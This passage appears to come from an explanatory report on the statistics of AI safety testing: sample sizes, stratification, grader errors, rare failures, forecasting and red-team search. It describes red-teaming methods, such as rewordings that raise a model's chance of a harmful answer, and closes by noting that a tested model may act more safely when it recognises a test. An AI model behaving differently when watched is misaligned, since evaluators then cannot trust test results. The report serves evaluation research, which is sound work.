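The formulas assume that each item provides independent information, which prompts written from the same template usually don't. Kaur's earlier figure, that groups of 25 similar prompts can leave a test with only 29% of its nominal information, comes from a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of items in each family of similar prompts, and *r* is the correlation between results within a family. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. In Kaur's example, *m* is 25 and *r* is 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4.

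Correlation between items made from the same template can cancel much of the precision gained by allocating more items to the tail, where test builders often rely on templates. If that correlation is 0.1, 300 tail items made from 12 templates with 25 variants each give about as much precision as 88 independent items, so the half-width of the tail's confidence interval is 6.8 points instead of 3.7. Sixty templates with five variants each would be equivalent to about 214 independent items and reduce the half-width to 4.4 points. Writing more variants of the original 12 templates would hardly help, because the effective sample could never exceed 120.

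Collecting several responses to the same prompt has a similar effect, probably with a higher correlation. Kaur recommends estimating the correlation from the test itself and using a statistical model that includes it, because the effective sample size is only an approximation. Evaluators can't do either unless they record which template each prompt came from.

### Many small strata

A test that covers dozens of languages or subjects may have only 20 or 30 items in each, too few for a useful estimate. Survey statisticians handle this with small area estimation, which combines a stratum's own result with a prediction based on the other strata:

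smoothed estimate = γ × stratum's own result + (1 − γ) × prediction

The weight γ, which lies between 0 and 1, equals *V* / (*V* + *d*), where *V* is the variance of the true rates around the prediction and *d* is the sampling variance of the stratum's own result. The more items a stratum has, the smaller *d* is and the less the other strata affect its estimate. Suppose a stratum has 4 failures in 25 items, or 16%, while the prediction from the other strata is 6%. If true rates typically differ from the prediction by about 5 percentage points, γ is 0.32 and the smoothed estimate is 9.2%. With 40 failures in 250 items, γ would be 0.82 and the estimate 14.2%.

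Kawano and colleagues tested how well small samples could estimate a model's performance on each of 34 types of benchmark question. They already had the results of Microsoft's phi-4 model on all 9,324 questions, so they could compare each estimate with the true figure. They repeatedly sampled about a tenth of the questions, or roughly 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when they used each type's own result and 5.9 points with their best smoothing method.

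Smoothing alone barely helped. Most of the improvement came from adding information about the questions, in this case how many earlier models had answered each one correctly. With answers from only one earlier model, the lowest error was 7.0 to 7.2 points. A simpler method that treated that model's answers as direct predictions of phi-4's raised the error to about 10.5 points.

Safety evaluators could use earlier models' failures in the same way, but they might have none for a language that nobody has tested. Smoothing also pulls the estimates for unusual strata towards the rest, which is a particular drawback for safety because an unusually high failure rate may be the most important finding in the test. In the example above, the evaluators would report 9.2% for a stratum in which they had observed 16%. They should publish both figures, and the best response to an alarming result in a small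 stratum is to test more items from it.

Having many strata also makes false alarms likely. If a model does equally well in 40 languages and evaluators test each one for a difference at the 5% level, they should expect about two to look different by chance. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when breaking down search results by subject and popularity. This standard correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported.

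### Graders that make more mistakes in some strata

As the multilingual tests showed, a model grader can make more mistakes in some strata than in others. Suppose a grader catches 95% of the invented assistant's failures in the head and torso but only 70% in the tail, where it often lacks the facts needed to check an answer. It also wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers in every tier. The measured failure rates would be 1.9% in the head, 3.8% in the torso and 9.3% in the tail, compared with true rates of 1%, 3% and 12%. The weighted total would be 3.5%, fairly close to the true 3.15%, so checking only the total would miss the errors within each tier.

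If the evaluators know the grader's error rates in a stratum, they can correct for them:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the tail, the corrected rate is (9.3% − 1%) / (70% − 1%), or 12%. People have to grade some of the same answers to estimate the error rates. With few human labels, these estimates can be far off, and the correction can make the result less accurate.

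Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make the correction more stable. They estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, using a small set of answers graded by both people and the model and a much larger set graded only by the model. They also restrict each error rate to a range that is plausible given the human labels. The resulting estimate varies less from sample to sample, but it will be slightly biased if the range is wrong.

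The stratified version estimated a separate error rate for each group of answers. On a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% compared with existing methods when human labels were scarce. The version without strata reduced it by about 9%. However, the groups were based on the grader's confidence, not on language or popularity. If a grader is confidently wrong about answers in Hausa, those mistakes would fall in the same group as its easy English cases, so evaluators who care about languages should estimate error rates by language.

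Their analysis also shows that when failures are rare, a mistake in the false-alarm rate causes far more bias than an equally large mistake in the detection rate, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and could trigger a false alarm. At a true failure rate of 1%, the false-alarm mistake causes about 99 times as much bias. People should therefore spend much of their time checking acceptable answers in a stratum with few failures.

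*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for how many human ratings are needed, based on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. If *R*² is 0.7, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 model ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. Even with unlimited model ratings, matching that precision would take at least 60 human ratings. If *R*² is zero, the model's ratings don't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

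Kim also calculated the benefit of doing more human reviews in strata where the grader is less reliable. When *R*² was 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in another, this reduced the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9%. When the values were 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%. Varying the review rate is therefore a minor refinement, although every stratum still needs enough human labels to show whether the grader works there.

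A grader's scores can correlate better with human ratings on rare cases than on common ones. Pinterest's model grader rates how relevant search results are. Its scores for rare American queries had a correlation of 0.78 with scores based on human ratings, compared with 0.67 for the most popular queries, although its errors on individual queries were more spread out for the rare ones. Language made a bigger difference, with an overall correlation of 0.82 in the United States but only about 0.61 in Germany and 0.62 in France.

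### Stopping early

Grading is expensive, so developers may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose they will release a model if its failure rate is below 5%. They check the results after every 100 items and stop once the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below that limit. An ordinary interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at any one check, so checking repeatedly makes them more likely to approve the model wrongly than checking once would.

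Hait's solution uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals calculated so that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. Evaluators can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose, but each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval at the same point.

The number of test items needed depends on what the evaluators want to guarantee. If they need a valid interval only for the total, they can draw each item from the target distribution and treat the results as a single stream. If they need a separate guarantee for every stratum and build the total from those, the interval for the total is at least √*J* times as wide, where *J* is the number of strata. For three tiers, the interval is at least 1.7 times as wide, and reaching the same conclusion takes at least about three times as many items. For ten languages,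 those factors are at least about 3.2 and ten.

These factors come from a simplified case with equally weighted strata, and Hait notes that other researchers have found sharper methods for the total. But the choice of guarantee matters much more than fine adjustments to the allocation. Hait's rule for minimising the width with separate guarantees would allocate 748, 598 and 654 items to the invented tiers, close to Neyman's 790, 565 and 645. Developers who stop early to save money will usually have to give up some certainty about individual strata, most likely about rare cases.

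### What happened when people tried it

No published safety test seems to combine all of these steps, but researchers and companies have tried most of them on other problems.

Pinterest's search evaluation comes closest to stratifying by popularity. Each stratum combines a subject, such as beauty or art, with a popularity tier, and the company allocates queries among the strata by the optimal rule. Wang and colleagues report that the standard deviation with 2,000 queries was 0.184 in a simple random sample and 0.096 in the stratified design, a reduction of 48%. (The paper gives 52%, which is the share that remained.) Stratifying and increasing the sample to 5,000 queries let the company detect changes in relevance of 0.25% or less, when it had previously needed changes of 1.3% to 1.5%.

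The gain is much larger than in the invented example because relevance scores differ mainly between kinds of query. Pass-or-fail results with few failures don't follow this pattern, so a safety evaluator shouldn't expect to halve the standard deviation. Pinterest could use the design only after it had replaced most human grading with a model, because filling so many strata was too expensive when people graded everything.

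*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Neyman allocation to reduce the cost of testing 304 models on 207,843 items, mostly about skills and professional knowledge in Chinese. For each model, the system first tests 5% of the items in each stratum to see how much the results vary. It then allocates further testing by Neyman's rule, adjusted for cost, and stops testing a stratum once its interval is narrow enough. Fang and colleagues estimate that this cut the total cost from $69,000 to $20,700. For 50 models that they also tested on every item, the rankings from the partial and full tests had a correlation of 0.96.

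That is good evidence that the method preserves rankings, but weaker evidence that it would measure failure rates accurately in each stratum. The test doesn't yet cover safety, and a short pilot works less well when failures are rare. In the invented example, a pilot with 5% of the 2,000 items, divided in proportion to use, would include 60 head items, with a 55% chance that none would fail. The estimated variation would then be zero, and Neyman's rule, applied literally, would give the head no further items, even though it accounts for 60% of use. Setting a minimum number of items for every stratum avoids this.

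Pilots can also make the estimated failure rate too low on average. If a stratum happens to show few failures in the pilot, it looks predictable and gets few further items, so the low estimate stands. If it happens to show many, it gets more items, which tend to correct the high estimate.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much such refinements add to a simple design. They used datasets in which people had already judged every answer, either by picking the better of two or by deciding whether the cited evidence supported it. The simple design sorted answers into strata by an automatic score, sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. Using the scores a second time to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

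Learning the allocation from a pilot gave mixed results. A cautious version, which moved only part of the way towards the allocation learned from the pilot, beat allocation based on scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on the preference data. Even for the question-answering systems, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Unequal allocation could also increase the error, because some answers with confident automatic scores had very mixed human labels. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which is sensible for a team without good earlier data.

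The comparison of test-selection methods by Asgari and colleagues points the same way. One of the 13 methods they tried on their code models grouped items by the model's confidence and then applied Neyman's rule. With 200 items per test, its typical error in estimating accuracy was larger than that of simple random sampling on all three tasks:

| Task | Simple random sampling | Strata by confidence, Neyman allocation | Strata spread over the range of confidence |
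|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate code | 2.5 points | 4.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Finding maintenance problems | 3.4 points | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Finding security weaknesses | 3.4 points | 4.1 points | 3.1 points |

The method in the last column used the same confidence scores but chose its strata to cover the whole range from low to high. The Neyman method also beat random sampling on all three tasks when its strata were based on each item's distance from the model's training examples. The Neyman allocation rule can therefore work, but it needs strata that separate cases with different failure rates and a reasonable estimate of the variation within each stratum.

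The methods that estimated accuracy best did not find many failures. On the duplicate-code task, the method in the last column found about 42 failures in 200 items, almost the same as random sampling, while a method that targeted risky items found 83. A team that wants examples to fix should therefore search for failures separately and leave the results out of the accuracy estimate, unless it knows each item's chance of selection and can correct for it.

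With importance sampling, evaluators select likely failures more often and correct for this by giving each of them less weight, so an item that was five times as likely to be chosen counts a fifth as much. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, apply this method within strata. They allocate items to the strata in proportion to size because they consider Neyman's rule impractical without labelled data to estimate the variation within each stratum.

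The experiments tested this combination of stratifying and importance sampling on six datasets, using models that sort images or records into categories. On handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, random sampling would have needed about 900 labels to match the precision the combined method reached with 100. Stratifying alone gave no benefit there, while importance sampling alone was nearly eight times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the model's scores were a poor guide to its errors, but adding strata made the combined method 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, with 80 labels, the combined method was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient.

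To choose which items to test, a safety evaluator could replace the model's own scores with a lightweight grader's estimate of how likely each item is to be a failure. If the grader rates a real failure as harmless, that item has a small chance of selection, so the test will probably miss it. If the item is selected, it is weighted so heavily that it can distort the whole estimate. Including some items chosen at random limits both problems, especially in strata where nobody has checked the grader.

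## What can stratified sampling not fix?

Stratified sampling corrects the mix of cases in a test. It can't reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample, add strata that nobody thought to list, or measure each stratum's share of real use. Forecasting and adaptive search can fill some of these gaps, but both depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

### Very rare failures

If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three: after *n* prompts without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

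The rule also works in reverse, to choose the size of a test. Kaur calculates how many prompts keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%, and how often smaller tests would give one:

| True failure rate | Prompts needed | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | With 2,100 prompts | With 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
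| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Finding no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. In a product that handles a million requests a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that behaviour testers have almost no chance of seeing will still occur once a model is in wide use.

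Stratifying makes the problem worse if every stratum needs its own guarantee. Holding 100 strata to the 1-in-1,000 standard takes 100 × 2,995 prompts, or 299,500. Even then, if every stratum failed at exactly that rate, about five of them would show no failures by chance. Keeping the chance of any such stratum below 5% would take about 7,600 prompts per stratum, or 760,000 in total. Near-duplicate prompts would raise these numbers further.

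Evaluators could instead spread about 3,000 prompts over 100 strata of equal size, with 30 in each. If they saw no failures, they could bound the overall failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, but the rate in any single stratum only at about 1 in 10.

Stratified sampling does help when failures cluster and evaluators know where. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 1,000 requests overall, and all the failures fall in a stratum that makes up 1% of use. The failure rate in that stratum is 1 in 10, so 29 prompts sampled from it are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%.

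Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. With the number of prompts in the table's second column, a system that fails half as often as the limit would pass only about 22% of the time. Comparing two models is harder still. Kaur estimates that a 520-prompt test has a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

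The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To approve the release, the regulator needs a test with no failures that is large enough to cut those odds a hundredfold. If an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, that takes 915 prompts when the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it fails on 1 in 10,000. For failures rarer than about 1 in 70,000, passing all of 100,000 prompts would cut the odds by less than half. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for categories with failures this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

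A failure can also be rare among a model's answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Some of this increase may be grader error, because a grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests. Even so, sampling prompts from every stratum reveals little about rare answers if the model answers each prompt only once.

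### Strata nobody listed

Evaluators can estimate how much a sample has missed, even though they can't tell what it missed. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The formula is:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of cases in the sample

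Suppose evaluators draw 10,000 requests at random from a log, sort them into types and find 300 types that occur only once. They can then estimate that about 3% of future requests will belong to types that are not on their list. Any of the 10,000 requests could have been the last to arrive, and it would have been of a new type only if no other request shared its type, which is true of 300 of them. Even if the system failed on every request of an unlisted type, its overall failure rate would be at most about 3 percentage points higher than its rate on the listed types.

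*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error that holds for any mix of types. With 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 5 percentage points, so the true share in the example could be anywhere up to 8%. The error is typically smaller. The estimate also covers only the people whose requests are in the log.

Software testers use the same idea in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause an error. *STADS* (2018) treats the inputs as a sample of animals and the program's behaviours as species. The number of behaviours seen only once gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. This is useful even when testers have found no bugs. According to *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026), the chance that the next input exposes a bug is no higher than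 the chance that it reaches new code, which testers can estimate.

All of this assumes that cases arrive independently from a mix that doesn't change, which isn't true of directed search. Many fuzzers create new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of hitting a particular error rises as they go. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that account for it. According to the summary in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), they found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

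A red team would distort the estimate even more, because the result would depend on how the team worked rather than on how many kinds of failure the model has. If its members found one trick that worked and submitted 200 variations, few types of failure would appear only once, and the formula would give a low estimate of how much remained to be found. If they were told to find something different each time, nearly every failure would be the only one of its type, and the estimate would be high.

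Counting types also requires a rule for when two failures are the same. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this and the lack of independence as reasons why methods for counting fish in a lake don't carry over to fuzzing. The choice of rule can change the result. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied this kind of reasoning to 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis code. About 95% of the admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times, but broader diagnostic groups would have given a lower figure. Although the paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, it calculated these results from the observed shares alone, which treats diagnoses missing from the sample as if they never occur.

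No published study seems to have applied Good–Turing estimation to red teaming of language models. The closest work, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), addresses when a developer can stop testing. Its method draws sessions at random and, after each one, calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. The limits stay valid however often the developer checks them.

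In a test of the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, an AI judge identified 538 types of failure. About 15% of the sessions, or roughly 750, contained a failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new type had fallen below 10%. That is a modest guarantee for so much testing, partly because the failures were sorted so finely. Most types had only one or two examples, and new ones kept turning up. Broader types would have let testing stop sooner but would have grouped different failures together.

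In a second version, a cheaper automatic labeller judged every session, and the method checked only some of its verdicts against reference labels. In this experiment, the reference labels also came from AI judges. This version needed an average of 896 reference labels instead of 3,045, but it needed 8,943 sessions. Li, Hays and colleagues also let testers favour some tasks over others, provided they know how likely each task is in the test and in real use, and the ratio of those two probabilities stays within a fixed limit. A red-teamer who improvises each message can't supply those probabilities. The method also doesn't distinguish a trivial new failure from a catastrophic one.

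### Weights that are unknown or change

Usage logs are private, so outsiders usually have to guess each stratum's share of real use. Suppose they know the invented assistant's failure rates exactly (1% for the head, 3% for the torso and 12% for the tail) and know that torso cases make up 25% of use, but know only that the tail makes up between 10% and 30%. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 4.8%, and adding test items would not narrow that range.

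Even correct weights go out of date as usage changes. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that in some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still below 10%. If usage grows fastest where it is now lowest, languages with a small share of today's requests will need larger weights.

Developers can update the weights from recent traffic. They could also publish each stratum's share of requests without releasing any conversations, which would let outsiders recalculate the overall failure rate. But new weights don't help when the cases within a stratum change, such as when users start giving an agent longer tasks in the same language and on the same subjects. The old failure rate for that stratum is then wrong, and only new tests can correct it.

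### Forecasting from the worst cases

A test that finds no failures scores all harmless answers the same, although some prompts may have come much closer to producing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that a test was too small to show. For each prompt, it estimates the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour.

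Their forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. For example, the top ten of 1,000 queries can be used to predict the highest probability among 100,000.

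In a test of the method, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. The method then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, were too low 72% of the time.

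The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A developer could reasonably use such forecasts as a warning, but not as proof that a failure is rare enough to ignore.

Most of these tests also measured only the probability of one fixed sentence, which is narrower than harm. A smaller experiment used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. All the models are now old. None of the forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six.

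The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it can extend a test to more queries of the same kind but can't correct a popularity-skewed test. If a rare language produces most of the dangerous answers and the test omits it, the ten highest probabilities will come from other languages and the line may be far too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study differences between the two distributions, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

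Later work estimates the elicitation probabilities from fewer answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a form of importance sampling: it samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then reweights them to match the original. The estimates were close to those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

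The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A stratum that includes only one wording of each request could therefore look far safer than it is.

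Forecasts based on 30% of the rewordings closely matched the risk on the other 70%. But this was a fairly easy test, because the random split would usually have put versions of the same request on both sides. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models, and the grader's mistakes carry over into its forecasts.

At still lower probabilities, estimates depend heavily on the method used. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used tiny models and a harmless event, the model's choice of a particular next word or word fragment, so that they could compare the estimates with results from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Methods that searched for inputs causing the event often found none and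 estimated the probability as zero. Another method consistently overestimated it. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer on average, but its errors varied more from one event to another.

The best-ranked method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. The method that overestimated ranked best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be for a catastrophic failure. An estimate of zero from a search is the most dangerous result, because it looks like evidence of safety when the search may have missed failures.

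### Adaptive search

An adaptive search uses the model's earlier answers to decide what to try next, so it can find failures that a random sample of any practical size would miss. Kaur argues that such a search is evidence about a model's safety only if it succeeds more often against unsafe systems than against safe ones. A safe system here is one whose risk is acceptable, even if it sometimes fails.

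The table shows how much one complete search should shift the odds. The first three pairs of success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and the last is another invented example.

| Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | If the search fails, odds shift towards safe by a factor of | If it succeeds, odds shift towards unsafe by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
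| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1% | 1.4 | 30 |

A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a search provides. The search in the last row usually fails even against unsafe systems, so a failure is only weak evidence that a system is safe, but a success is strong evidence that it is unsafe. In every row, a harmful answer that testers can reproduce still proves that the model can give it, and the developer may want to fix it whatever the odds.

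To use such a table, evaluators have to measure both success rates. For the first, Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires systems that evaluators already know to be acceptably safe. Repeating a search adds independent evidence only if the testers start from scratch, with a different person or random seed.

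A search may succeed only by turning up an input that nobody would ever type, or fail because it covered the wrong inputs or ended too soon. Jones and colleagues note both kinds of error and suggest combining search with forecasts, since the two depend on different assumptions. They also used forecasts to decide whether a fixed budget was better spent on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Using the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

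Stratified sampling can't extend a risk estimate to attackers who are better equipped than the testers. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), an estimate of the risk remaining after software testing holds for an attacker whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. A red team with a week and last year's methods can't rule out failures that a better-equipped group might find after release.

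The tested model may act more safely when it recognises a test. If the reference model does not do the same, the search will succeed less often against the tested model than the positive control suggests. A failed search would then be weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies, and better strata or more prompts would not correct the error.
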